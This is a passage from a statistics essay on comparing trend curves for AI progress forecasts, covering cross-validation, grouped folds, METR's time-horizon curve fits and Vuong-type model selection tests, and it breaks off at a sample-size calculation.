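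Cross-validation estimates the expected squared error of a curve, fitted to a training set of the size used, on a new observation whose date is drawn from the same distribution as the existing dates. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) shows that, for independent observations, the expected score depends on the splitting scheme only through the size of the training sets. Because those sets are smaller than the full sample, the score usually slightly overstates the error of a curve fitted to all the data. With $p$ parameters and $n$ observations, the expected error of a correct curve is roughly $\sigma^2(1+p/n)$. Training on 12 of 15 observations, as in five-fold cross-validation, raises this from 1.13 to 1.17 times $\sigma^2$ for a straight line, and from 1.33 to 1.42 for a curve with five parameters. Five-fold cross-validation therefore penalizes flexible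 curves slightly more than leave-one-out does.

The condition that new observations have "the same spread" as the old ones matters more than this small bias. Breiman and Spector (1992) found surprisingly large differences between the case where new observations have the same x-values as the old ones and the case where their x-values are drawn afresh from the same distribution. Future AI models fit neither case, because their release dates all fall after those in the data. Cross-validation does measure the relevant error for some predictions from scaling laws, such as the loss of another small model within the range of compute already covered.

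### Which curve's error?

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed in *Cross-validation* that the cross-validated error tracks the average error of curves fitted to many hypothetical datasets of the same kind. A forecaster would like to know the error of the particular curve they have just fitted, which is a different quantity.

They proved this for least squares in a linear model with normal noise of constant variance. In that setting, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, while the true error of the fitted curve depends only on its coefficients, which are statistically independent of the residuals. Given the dates, the cross-validated error therefore contains no information about whether noise made this particular fit better or worse than usual. If noise happened to tilt the whole trend line upwards, the tilt would not affect the residuals. The forecaster would learn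 just as much about the first line's error by cross-validating a second dataset with the same dates.

For a curve with few parameters, this makes little difference inside the range of the data. In the 15-point example, a slope that is one standard error too steep shifts the line by $0.42\sigma$ at the newest model, which adds $0.17\sigma^2$ to the squared error there. The same slope error shifts a forecast by $1.25\sigma$ if the forecast extends as far past the newest model as the data extend before it.

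### How uncertain is the score?

The obvious way to put an error bar on a cross-validated error is to take the standard deviation of the $n$ squared errors and divide by $\sqrt n$. This treats them as independent, and they are not. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, wrote the true variance, for folds of $m$ observations, as

$$\text{Var}(\text{CV})=\frac1n\big[v+(m-1)\,\omega+(n-m)\,\gamma\big].$$

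Here $v$ is the variance of a single squared error, $\omega$ is the covariance between two squared errors in the same fold, which share a fitted curve, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two squared errors in different folds. Squared errors in different folds covary because their training sets overlap and because each observation helped to fit the curve that predicted the other.

They proved that no formula estimates this variance without bias for every possible distribution of the data. To see why, let $\mu$ be the unknown mean of the squared errors. From one run of cross-validation we can average their squares, their products within folds and their products across folds. These averages have expected values $v+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$. To reproduce the variance we must weight them by $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. Those weights add up to 1, so the result includes an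 unwanted $\mu^2$, which would only cancel if the weights added up to 0. More loosely, one dataset gives one average, and a single average can't show how much averages vary between datasets. Reshuffling the folds doesn't help, because the data are still the same.

The theorem also covers leave-one-out and the difference between two models' errors, so it applies directly to choosing a curve. A forecaster can still compute error bars by using an approximation or making assumptions about the data, but error bars that ignore the covariances can be too narrow. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 explanatory variables, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Trend curves with two or three parameters are far more stable than that. But Bengio and Grandvalet found that when the data contained outliers, $\gamma$ contributed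 about as much to the variance as $v$ did, even with up to 20 observations per parameter, compared with five for a three-parameter curve fitted to 15 AI models.

Statisticians have also disagreed about which $K$ gives the least variable score. Leave-one-out has a reputation for high variance, which *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* attributes mainly to unstable fitting methods. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derived an exact formula for the variance and found that, to a first approximation, it does not depend on $K$. Under reasonable conditions on the model, leave-one-out has the smallest variance. Their result assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution, an assumption that a series of improving AI models violates.

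A good error bar for each curve would still not be enough to tell which curve is better. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) gives an example in which standard intervals are accurate for the error of one fitted model but far too narrow for the difference in error between two versions of it with slightly different settings. When two fits are nearly identical, their errors differ so little that small instabilities in the fitting are large by comparison. An exponential and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling could well have the same problem.

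### When the smaller error finds the better curve

If one of two curves truly predicts better, cross-validation may or may not identify it as data accumulate, depending on how fast the gap between the two shrinks.

Imagine that the better curve is almost exactly right and the worse one sits a typical distance $d$ from the truth. Over $n_2$ held-out observations, the worse curve's total squared error is larger by about $n_2d^2$. Noise in the observations makes this difference fluctuate with a standard deviation of about $2\sigma d\sqrt{n_2}$. The signal is therefore about

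$$\frac{d\sqrt{n_2}}{2\sigma}$$

times the noise. If the worse curve has the wrong shape, $d$ settles at a fixed value and more data will eventually expose it, however the forecaster splits the sample. If both families contain the truth, $d$ is only estimation error. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of observations used for fitting, so the ratio depends on $n_2/n_1$ and no longer improves with the size of the sample.

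Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, proved a general version of this condition and illustrated it with a straight line, a quadratic and a smoothing spline (a flexible curve), using 100 to 1,600 observations. When the true relationship had a sharp local dip, averaging over repeated splits picked the spline almost every time, even with only a tenth of the data held out. When it was a gentle quadratic, the success rate rose with the sample size. When it was a straight line, more data at a fixed split ratio did not help distinguish the line from the quadratic, which was more general than necessary. The theorem allows the noise variance to differ between observations, as long as it stays below some limit.

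Leave-one-out does badly in the last of these cases, and the arithmetic is simple. Ing shows that in large samples, adding one needless parameter to a correct linear model changes the leave-one-out error by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(2-Z^2),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The 2 is in effect a penalty for the extra parameter, and $Z^2$ is what the parameter gains by fitting noise. Leave-one-out keeps the parameter whenever $Z^2$ exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time. Both terms shrink at the same rate, so the figure is still 16% with a million observations. Needed parameters are safe, because dropping one raises the error by an amount that does not shrink.

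Yang worked out when cross-validation picks an unnecessarily complex model in a simple case, the choice between a mean of zero and a mean estimated from the data. If the true mean is zero and the forecaster averages over all splits with $n_1$ of the $n$ observations used for fitting, cross-validation wrongly picks the estimated mean when its squared $t$-statistic exceeds $1+n/n_1$. With leave-one-out on 15 observations, this happens about 17% of the time. In large samples, it happens about 8% of the time if half the data are used for fitting and about 0.1% if a tenth are. For linear regression, Shao had proved in 1993 that cross-validation is sure to find the smallest correct model as the data grow only if the held-out share approaches 100% while the training set still grows without limit. This advice doesn't help with 15 AI models, because a tenth of the data would be only one or two models.

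The fault matters little for prediction inside the data, where a needless parameter adds only about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error. It matters more to someone who treats the chosen curve as a finding about the world. Suppose progress on the ECI really followed a straight line and a forecaster used leave-one-out to compare that line with a two-segment one. The forecaster would wrongly find a change of pace about one time in six if the break date was fixed in advance, and more often after searching for the best date.

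*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes another way leave-one-out favours flexible fits. Removing an unusually high value lowers the average of the remaining data, so a fit that stays close to that average predicts too low when the held-out value is high. This raises the measured error of fits that a prior or a penalty pulls strongly towards the mean. Breiman and Spector found five-fold cross-validation better than leave-one-out at choosing among smaller versions of a regression model.

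These problems are less damaging when every candidate is misspecified, as with most AI trends. Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, sorted selection methods into classes, and leave-one-out is not in the class that is valid when some model of fixed size is correct. But if the best-fitting members of two misspecified families have different errors, leave-one-out will, given enough data, pick the family whose best member has the lower average error over the dates in the sample.

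### Observations that belong together

So far we have assumed that the held-out observations are unrelated to the rest. But AI data contain many related observations, such as versions of one base model, models from one company, and tasks built on one template. If models related to a held-out model stay in the data used to fit the curve, a flexible curve can predict the held-out model's result by reproducing theirs.

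Suppose 15 models come from five companies, three from each, and there is no trend. Each company's models share a random deviation, and each model also has its own, both with a variance of 1. One forecaster predicts the overall mean for every model. Another predicts the average of the nearest group on the chart, which is the model's own company if any of that company's models remain in the training set.

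| | Expected squared error, leaving out one model | Expected squared error, leaving out one company |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.99 | 2.33 |
| Nearest group | 1.50 | 3.33 |

The copying rule has the lower leave-one-out error, and it is the right choice for predicting another model from one of the same five companies. The overall mean is better for a model from a new company, but the forecaster can find this out only by holding out whole companies.

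Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give the general criterion that cross-validation is unbiased if held-out observations are related to the training data in the same way as future observations will be. Correlation alone does not cause bias, and they criticise the common belief that it always rules out ordinary cross-validation. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the approach to deep learning and make the same distinction between new observations of a known entity and observations of a new entity.

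Leave-one-out error can also be a poor guide to forecasting when observations on neighbouring dates are closely related. Adin and colleagues simulated 2,000 successive temperatures and compared two models. One predicted temperature from a distorted measurement of sunlight, and the other ignored sunlight and relied on nearby temperatures. The nearby-temperature model had the lower leave-one-out mean squared error, 0.116 against 0.125. When they also removed the observations most closely related to each held-out point, its error rose to 0.30, against 0.126 for the sunlight model. They then forecast 100 future points from each of 500 starting dates. The sunlight model did much better, with an average root-mean-square error of 0.33 against 0.80. For trends over time, expanding-window validation avoids this problem because it never uses later observations to predict earlier ones.

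### METR's comparison of success curves

METR used grouped folds in its March 2026 analysis of time horizons to compare success curves for individual AI models, not trends over release dates. The roughly 230 tasks in the enlarged suite fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. For each AI model and task family, METR fitted the curve without that model's attempts at the family, then predicted the model's success rate on each of the family's tasks. It scored the predictions by squared error and by log loss, the logarithmic penalty it also uses to fit its curves, and weighted each family by the square root of its size.

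METR tried about a dozen kinds of fit. Several were variants of the usual logistic curve, including one with the same slope for all AI models and one with a "reliability ceiling" that caps the chance of success at 99.5%. Others had a different shape. The Cauchy curve,

$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan(x),$$

allows many more failures on easy tasks: at $x=6.9$ it leaves a 4.6% chance of failure, where the logistic leaves 0.1%. The Weibull curve treats failure like a death in a survival study. The nonparametric fits, such as local regression (LOESS) and isotonic regression, assume no formula. Isotonic regression requires only that success never rises as tasks get longer.

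The logistic with a common slope did best on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently added more noise than information, much as in the earlier example where ignoring a real jump in the ECI gave better predictions. The common slope had a small advantage, though, because other AI models' attempts at the held-out family still helped to estimate it. LOESS, the Weibull curve and three versions of the logistic with separate slopes (METR's original, its corrected version and the one with the reliability ceiling) did similarly well, but the Cauchy curve did worse.

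Yet the choice made a large difference to the horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Going by METR's figures, the common slope lowers the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes. It raises the 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 35 minutes, because it is steeper than the slope fitted to Opus 4.6 alone. The scores can be close despite these differences because each score averages over all the tasks in the suite. Most of the tasks are far shorter than 12 hours, and the curves largely agree on those. Few held-out families test the part of the curve that sets the horizon.

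How tasks are divided into folds may affect which curve has the lower error. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) used METR's data on 18 AI models and found that isotonic regression beat the logistic in five-fold cross-validation, with a mean squared error of 0.1115 against 0.1212 and a log loss of 0.368 against 0.376. Isotonic regression was not among the close contenders in METR's test. Gulyas describes ordinary five-fold cross-validation and does not mention keeping task families together. If the folds split families, isotonic regression could have gained by adapting to clusters of similar tasks with similar lengths, and its advantage might not carry over to new families. The choice of curve had much less effect on the trend over time. Gulyas's 50% horizons doubled every 121 days with the logistic and every 130 days with isotonic regression.

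## How can one test whether one curve really predicts better?

A curve can have the smaller cross-validated error by chance. Jiang and colleagues give the example of two models that score 100 and 102 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common score that weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The usual rule is to choose the model with the lower score, but it has no cutoff for deciding whether a gap of 2 is more than luck. A statistical test provides one by comparing the gap with how much such gaps vary from sample to sample.

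### Vuong's test

Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, tested whether two models are equally close to the truth. Neither model has to be correct. Vuong measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler distance, which requires each model to supply a full probability distribution for every observation, such as a curve plus normal noise. If $h(y|t)$ is the true density of the measurement $y$ at date $t$, and $f(y|t;\theta)$ is the first model's density, the distance is

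$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log h(y|t)-\log f(y|t;\theta)\big].$$

This is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that make it smallest, so that they pick out the best-fitting member under this loss, and let $\gamma^*$ be the same for a second model $g$. The unknown $h$ appears in both distances and cancels when we subtract one from the other. The hypothesis of equal distance (the null hypothesis) is therefore

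$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(y|t;\theta^*)}{g(y|t;\gamma^*)}\right]=0.$$

To test it, fit both models by maximum likelihood and compute the log ratio $\Lambda_i$ of the two fitted densities at each of the $n$ observations. With $\bar\Lambda$ for the average, the statistic is

$$T=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar\Lambda}{\hat\omega},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Lambda_i-\bar\Lambda)^2.$$

If the two best-fitting members are different but equally distant from the truth, $T$ is approximately standard normal in large samples. A forecaster rejects equality at the 5% level when $T$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and the sign of $T$ shows which model is better. Suppose the first model's log density is higher by 0.05 on average over 100 observations, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $T=1.25$, which could easily be due to chance. With the same average and standard deviation over 400 observations,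 $T=2.5$.

When both models assume normal noise with the same known variance $\sigma^2$, the test compares their squared errors, because the log ratio is the second model's squared error minus the first's, divided by $2\sigma^2$.

### When the two best curves coincide

The normal approximation requires $\omega^2$, the variance of the log ratio at the two best-fitting members, to be above zero. It is zero if those members are the same curve, which can happen with the overlapping pair from earlier, the two-segment line and the quadratic. If progress follows a straight line, both best-fitting members are that line and the log ratio is zero for every observation. The numerator and denominator of $T$ then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio may not be approximately normal.

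The variation that remains comes from errors in estimating the parameters. Vuong showed that twice the summed log ratio then follows a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. *Model selection tests for truncated vine copulas under nested hypotheses* (Nishi and Kawasaki, 2025) restates the formula. The weights depend on both models, and some can be negative. For nested models, this distribution always applies under the null, because the larger family can only tie with the smaller one if its best member belongs to both. Even so, Nishi and Kawasaki discuss an established method for simplifying models of many dependent variables that applies the normal version to nested models.

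Vuong's own solution for overlapping models has two steps. The analyst first tests whether $\omega^2=0$, using $n\hat\omega^2$ as the statistic. If that test does not reject, the analyst stops and accepts that the models are equally close. If it rejects, the analyst uses $T$ as before.

The normal version of the test can reject equality too often even when $\omega^2$ is above zero, as Shi (2015) showed in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*. Shi simulated 1,000 observations and compared a regression on 15 explanatory variables with a regression on one different variable. By construction, the two models were always equally far from the truth. When the variables carried no information, the normal version rejected equality 31% of the time at a nominal 5% level. When they carried a little, so that $\omega^2$ was small but positive, the normal and two-step versions both rejected equality 14% of the time,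 so the first step gave no protection.

Most of the excess comes from overfitting. In Shi's setting, each needless parameter raises the summed log-likelihood by one half on average, because it fits some of the noise. The larger model has 14 more parameters, which gives it an advantage of about 7. When the variables carry no information, $\sqrt n\,\hat\omega$ is typically about $\sqrt{16}=4$, so $T$ is typically around 1.75 even without any real difference between the models. Trend curves have far fewer parameters, so a five-parameter curve has an advantage of only about 1.5 over a two-parameter one, but this still matters if the two fits are so similar that $\hat\omega$ is tiny.

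### Three repairs

Shi subtracts an estimate of this bias, adjusts the variance estimate in the denominator, and finds the critical value by simulation. In large samples, the resulting test keeps its false-rejection rate at or below the stated level whether $\omega^2$ is zero, small or large. It also avoids the two-step test's reduced power to detect a real difference. On voter turnout data, Shi's test and the classical ones led to different conclusions.

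Schennach and Wilhelm (2017), in *A simple parametric model selection test*, keep the variance from vanishing by giving even-numbered observations slightly more weight in one model's likelihood and odd-numbered observations slightly more in the other's. If the two best curves are identical, the weighted difference compares one half of the sample with the other half. This difference has an average of zero and ordinary random variation, so the normal critical value is valid again. The method is about as easy to use as Vuong's original test, but splitting the sample adds noise, and Shi's test did better in Shi's own simulations.

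*A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) extends the approach to curves without a fixed formula. Its test does not require a preliminary test, a split sample, or simulated critical values.

The standard tests don't fully cover the choice between an exponential and a logistic curve, which is the comparison AI forecasters argue about most. Shi's theory requires each family's best-fitting parameters to lie strictly inside a bounded range. If the true trend is exponential, the best-fitting logistic has an infinite ceiling $K$. Rewriting the curve in terms of $1/K$ moves the best value to zero, but that is on the edge of the permitted range.

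### Squared error in place of likelihood

Many trend comparisons use squared error and never specify a probability distribution for the noise. Rivers and Vuong (2002) extended the test to general measures of fit, including squared error, and to data that are correlated over time. With squared error, the log ratio gives way to the error difference

$$\xi_i=\big(y_i-f(t_i;\hat\theta)\big)^2-\big(y_i-g(t_i;\hat\gamma)\big)^2,$$

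and the statistic is the average difference times $\sqrt n$, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test for comparing forecasts, has the same basic form. Uneven noise causes no special difficulty, because the standard deviation comes from the differences themselves and the formula never assumes that every measurement is equally precise.

The simple standard deviation is right only if the analyst fitted the curves by minimising the same error used to compare them. At the minimum, a small change in the parameters has almost no effect on the average error, so errors in estimating the parameters hardly matter. If the curves were fitted by minimising a different error, those estimation errors do matter, and the variance needs an extra term. Ge and colleagues' comparison has this problem because METR fitted its exponential in logarithms, while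 Ge and colleagues scored it in raw time.

Correlated observations also change the variance. Golden (2003), in *Discrepancy Risk Model Selection Test Theory*, derived a special case of the Rivers and Vuong result under assumptions that are easier to check. Suppose each error difference is correlated only with those up to $r$ places away, and that the average of these correlations is $\rho$. Under the null, the variance is then

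$$\mathbb{E}[\xi_i^2]\,(1+2r\rho).$$

If only neighbouring differences are correlated, with a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1.6 times what it would be for independent data. A statistic of 2.2 then falls to 1.74, and a result that appeared significant no longer is. Golden's theory also requires the data to be stationary, with every observation drawn from the same distribution, and frontier AI models do not meet this condition. Golden also kept Vuong's two-step procedure, so the test has the weakness that Shi later found in Vuong's original.

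### Tests of whether a model is correct

An older group of tests has a different null hypothesis, that one particular model is correct. Cox proposed the first of these tests in 1961. It compares the observed log-likelihood ratio of two models with the ratio expected if the model being tested were true.

The J test, which Davidson and MacKinnon introduced in 1981, does something similar with an ordinary regression. Fit the second curve and keep its fitted values $\hat y_i^{(2)}$. Then add them to the first model as an extra explanatory variable:

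$$y_i=f(t_i;\theta)+\alpha\,\hat y_i^{(2)}+u_i.$$

If the first model is correct, the second adds nothing and $\alpha$ should be zero. An estimate clearly different from zero is evidence against the first model. The analyst then swaps the models and tests the second, so the two tests together can reject both models, one, or neither.

Shi's simulated data show how the J test differs from Vuong's test. The outcome depends equally on two sets of variables, and each model includes only one set. The models are equally wrong, so Vuong's null hypothesis is true. But each model's fitted values contain information that the other model lacks, so with enough data the J test will reject both models.

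The arithmetic of the two approaches can still be almost identical. In *J- and MJ-Type Tests for Non-Nested Parametric Survival Models*, Tojeiro, Cribari-Neto and colleagues (2026) built a J-type test whose statistic is exactly the square of Vuong's. They simulate data from the model under test to find what values the statistic would take if that model were correct. They also point out that if exactly one of the two models is correct, Vuong's null must be false, because the correct model's distance from the truth is zero and the other's is not. Vuong's test only compares the two models with each other, so it cannot show that both are bad.

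The original J test assumes that every error has the same variance, so uneven noise can make it unreliable. To address this, Godfrey (2010), in *Robust Nonnested Testing for Ordinary Least Squares Regression*, combined robust standard errors with a wild bootstrap, which simulates new datasets that preserve the pattern of large and small errors. Following Davidson and MacKinnon, Godfrey also stressed that a rejection shows that a model is wrong but does not reliably indicate why. Rejecting one curve therefore does not establish that its rival is right.

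For AI trends, a test of whether a curve is correct is mostly useful as a warning. With enough data, a J test with good power would reject every simple function of date. A forecaster who still has to use one needs to test which one predicts more accurately.

### The empirical likelihood ratio test

Jiang and colleagues combined a test of equal accuracy with leave-one-out cross-validation. They developed the theory for additive regression models, which sum one smooth curve for each explanatory variable, and varying-coefficient models, which are linear in the variables but let the slopes change with some other quantity. They expect the method to work for other pairs of prediction models, but say that each pair needs its own study.

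The first step is to compute the leave-one-out error of each model for every observation, using the leverage shortcut where it applies. Write $\hat\varepsilon_{1,i}$ and $\hat\varepsilon_{2,i}$ for these errors. The error differences are

$$\hat\xi_i=\hat\varepsilon_{1,i}^{\,2}-\hat\varepsilon_{2,i}^{\,2},$$

and their average is the gap between the two cross-validated errors. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero.

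The next step uses empirical likelihood, a method that Owen developed in the late 1980s for testing averages without assuming a particular distribution. It gives each observation a weight $p_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The product of the weights is largest when they all equal $1/n$. The method then finds the weights that maximize this product while making the weighted average of the error differences zero, as the null hypothesis states. These weights stay close to $1/n$ if the observed average is near zero, but if one model has the smaller error on almost every observation, much more weight has to go to the few where it has the larger error.

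The solution is

$$p_i=\frac{1}{n\,(1+\lambda\hat\xi_i)},$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\hat\xi_i}{1+\lambda\hat\xi_i}=0.$$

The left-hand side falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so there is only one valid solution and a computer finds it in a few steps. The test statistic compares the adjusted weights with equal ones:

$$R=2\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+\lambda\hat\xi_i).$$

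If every difference has the same sign, no set of positive weights can make their average zero, so Jiang and colleagues set $R$ to infinity.

They proved that, under their conditions, $R$ has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples when the null of equal accuracy is true. This is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If $R$ is above 3.84, one can therefore reject equal accuracy at the 5% level and choose the model with the smaller cross-validated error. Otherwise, one does not reject equal accuracy.

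The statistic depends on both the average of the differences and how much they vary. Jiang and colleagues applied the test to 506 observations of house values in Boston. An additive model with seven variables beat a varying-coefficient model by 19.36 in average squared error, with $R=19.33$. It beat a smaller additive model by only 4.39, but with $R=30.53$. The evidence for the smaller gap was stronger because the differences varied much less between observations. The figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 18, against roughly 99 in the first comparison.

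### Ten models against five

Suppose a forecaster has leave-one-out errors for 15 AI models. Curve A has the smaller squared error for ten of them and curve B for the other five, always by the same margin. Take that margin as the unit, and subtract A's squared error from B's, so that $\hat\xi_i=1$ where A wins and $-1$ where B wins. The equation for the multiplier becomes

$$\frac{10}{1+\lambda}-\frac{5}{1-\lambda}=0,$$

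which gives $\lambda=\tfrac13$. Each of A's ten wins then has a weight of 0.05, and each of B's five has a weight of 0.10. Both groups add up to one half, so the weighted average is zero as required. The statistic is

$$R=2\big[10\log\tfrac43+5\log\tfrac23\big]\approx1.70.$$

A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 1.70 about 19% of the time, so the $p$-value is about 0.19. The forecaster does not reject equal accuracy, although A won twice as often as B. The Rivers and Vuong form gives nearly the same answer. The average difference is $\tfrac13$ and the standard deviation is 0.94, so the statistic is 1.37 and the $p$-value is 0.17.

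Both figures rely on large-sample approximations. With equal margins, the exact probability is the chance that 15 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as ten to five, which is 30%. The approximations therefore make the evidence for A look somewhat stronger than it is.

The number of wins matters here only because the margins are equal. If B's five wins were each by two units and A's ten were each by one unit, the average difference would be zero and so would $R$. With squared errors, a few large misses can erase the whole advantage of a curve that wins most of the comparisons.

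### The simulations

Jiang and colleagues compared their test with the generalized likelihood ratio test, which applies to nested models and generally assumes noise of constant variance, and with Liao and Shi's test, which they call the uniform Vuong test. They used samples of 1,000 and 1,500 observations and simulated 600 datasets for each setting.

The varying-coefficient model in this comparison used one explanatory variable, and the additive model also used a second. When the second variable had no effect, both models could represent the true relationship, and an ideal test would have rejected equality 5% of the time. In the settings with uneven noise, the noise level depended on the second variable. The table gives the false-rejection rates, in percent, for the two sample sizes.

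| Noise | Empirical likelihood ratio | Generalized likelihood ratio | Uniform Vuong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, even | 5.2 and 4.5 | 5.8 and 5.0 | 4.2 and 3.8 |
| Normal, uneven | 5.2 and 6.5 | 14.8 and 13.3 | 2.8 and 1.3 |
| Heavy-tailed, uneven | 5.2 and 5.7 | 13.8 and 12.3 | 2.0 and 0.8 |
| Normal with occasional large errors | 5.8 and 5.3 | 5.7 and 5.2 | 2.0 and 2.0 |

With 600 runs, the standard error at a true rate of 5% is 0.9 points, so all the rates for the empirical likelihood ratio test are compatible with 5%. The generalized likelihood ratio test rejected two to three times too often when the noise was uneven, because it counted changes in the size of the noise as an effect of the second variable.

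The uniform Vuong test's low false-alarm rates do little harm, though Jiang and colleagues count them as a failure too. When the second variable did have an effect, the uniform Vuong test detected it at least as often as their empirical likelihood ratio test in nearly every setting. With uneven normal noise, 1,000 observations and a weak effect, it detected the difference 62% of the time, compared with 45% for theirs. Because it also raises fewer false alarms, the uniform Vuong test is the better one to use, at least in these settings.

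They also tried cases where both models were wrong, which is closer to AI trends. In the simulation, one coefficient set how far the truth departed from the additive model, and another set how far it departed from the varying-coefficient model. With 1,500 observations and coefficients of 0.18 and 0.05, their test rejected equal accuracy in every run when the additive model had the larger coefficient, and in 92.5% of runs when the varying-coefficient model had it. With both coefficients at 0.18, the test rejected equal accuracy in 26.5% of runs. These rejections may be correct, because equal coefficients do not make the two models exactly equally accurate.

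### Does one distribution cover every case?

Jiang and colleagues say that the chi-squared limit holds whether the models are nested, nonnested or overlapping, so their test needs no preliminary step. But their theorem excludes many of these cases, because it requires the variance of the error differences, calculated at the two best-fitting members, to stay above some positive number. If the best-fitting members are the same curve, every difference is zero, and so is the variance.

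Their proof shows why the condition matters. In large samples, $R$ is approximately

$$\frac{n\,\bar\xi^{\,2}}{\text{Var}(\xi)},$$

the square of the Rivers and Vuong statistic with leave-one-out errors put in. When the best-fitting members coincide, this is the same zero-over-zero problem that Shi found in Vuong's test. Using empirical likelihood avoids a separate variance estimate but does not avoid the problem.

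The size of the error can be worked out for simple trends. Suppose progress follows a straight line with noise of constant variance $\sigma^2$, and a forecaster compares a straight line with a two-segment line whose break date is fixed in advance. Ing's formula, from the discussion of leave-one-out, puts the straight line ahead by $\sigma^2(2-Z^2)$ in summed squared error, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Each error difference is roughly twice the noise in that observation times the gap between the two fitted curves, and the squares of these differences add up to about $4\sigma^4Z^2$. So in large samples

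$$R\approx\frac{(2-Z^2)^2}{4Z^2}.$$

This exceeds 3.84 when $Z$ lies between −0.46 and 0.46, which happens about 35% of the time, or when $Z$ is beyond 4.4 in either direction, which almost never happens. The forecaster would therefore reject equality seven times as often as intended, nearly always in favour of the straight line.

Suppose the forecaster compares the two-segment line with the quadratic, and the true trend is still a straight line. Each curve has one unnecessary parameter, so the two leave-one-out penalties cancel. The same calculation gives $R\approx W^2/4$, where $W$ is standard normal, however similar the two bends are. $R$ then exceeds the critical value of 3.84 only about 0.01% of the time for this overlapping pair, compared with 35% for a nested pair, so the chi-squared distribution fits neither case.

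The rejections in favour of the straight line have some basis, because the fitted two-segment line does predict slightly worse. Its unneeded parameter adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the prediction error per observation. But the $p$-value no longer has its usual meaning, and a forecaster might mistake a very small advantage for strong evidence against a change of pace.

None of the simulations covers the case for which the theorem was built and which forecasters most often face, in which two different wrong curves are exactly equally accurate. In every setting where Jiang and colleagues measured false rejections, both models contained the truth. Their best-fitting members therefore coincided or grew closer as the sample grew, and the theorem's condition failed. The false rejection rates near 5% are encouraging for those designs, but the theorem does not explain them.

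Jiang and colleagues remark that no test is needed if the variance is zero. This is fair for prediction inside the range of the data, since two identical curves give identical predictions. It helps less in practice, because nobody knows the best-fitting members in advance, and a small positive variance can also distort the test. Plotting the two fitted curves first is a sensible precaution. If they nearly coincide over the observed dates, the chi-squared $p$-value is unreliable. Shi's test is a safer choice when likelihoods are available and the other conditions hold.

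### What rejection and non-rejection license

If the test's conditions hold, rejecting the hypothesis that two curves have equal expected error is evidence that one has lower expected error, and the forecaster can prefer that curve for predicting new observations like those in the sample. The result applies only to the chosen scale and weighting. The test also assumes independent observations, so 15 models from a few companies may provide less evidence than 15 independent results.

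Even when a test rejects the null hypothesis, the preferred curve may only be the less bad of two poor models. Its advantage may also be too small to affect any decision, because with enough data a test will detect even a tiny difference in squared error. A forecaster should therefore report the size of the difference along with the $p$-value.

Failing to detect a difference between two models' predictions does not show that there is none, particularly in a small sample. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as equivalent when the test does not reject, and in the Boston data they drop the age of the housing from the model because its statistic was only 0.82. Choosing the simpler model is still a reasonable rule when nothing favours the larger one.

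In the example of 15 models, testing other values of the average difference in the same way gives a 95% interval from 0.17 units in B's favour to 0.73 units in A's. The data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with an average advantage for A of more than twice the observed third of a unit. To claim that the curves predict about equally well, the forecaster would have to say in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

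The choice of curve would still matter even if the test showed a convincing tie. Shi notes that two models can be too similar for Vuong's normal approximation to work and still give quite different predictions outside the data. An exponential curve and a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would be such a pair.

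## Are there enough AI models to decide?

In the example of 15 AI models, curve A had the smaller error for twice as many models as curve B, but the test still could not distinguish the two curves. The number of models needed depends on how large the difference in error is compared with how much it varies from model to model.

### How many observations a test needs

Let $d$ be the expected error difference divided by its standard deviation:

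$$d=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\xi]}{\text{SD}(\xi)}.$$

With $n$ independent observations, the Rivers and Vuong statistic is roughly normal with mean $d\sqrt n$ and standard deviation 1. It is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96. (Significant results in the wrong direction are rare enough here to ignore.) A normal variable lands above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual target for a test's power, we therefore need $d\sqrt n-1.96=0.84$, or

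$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2.$$

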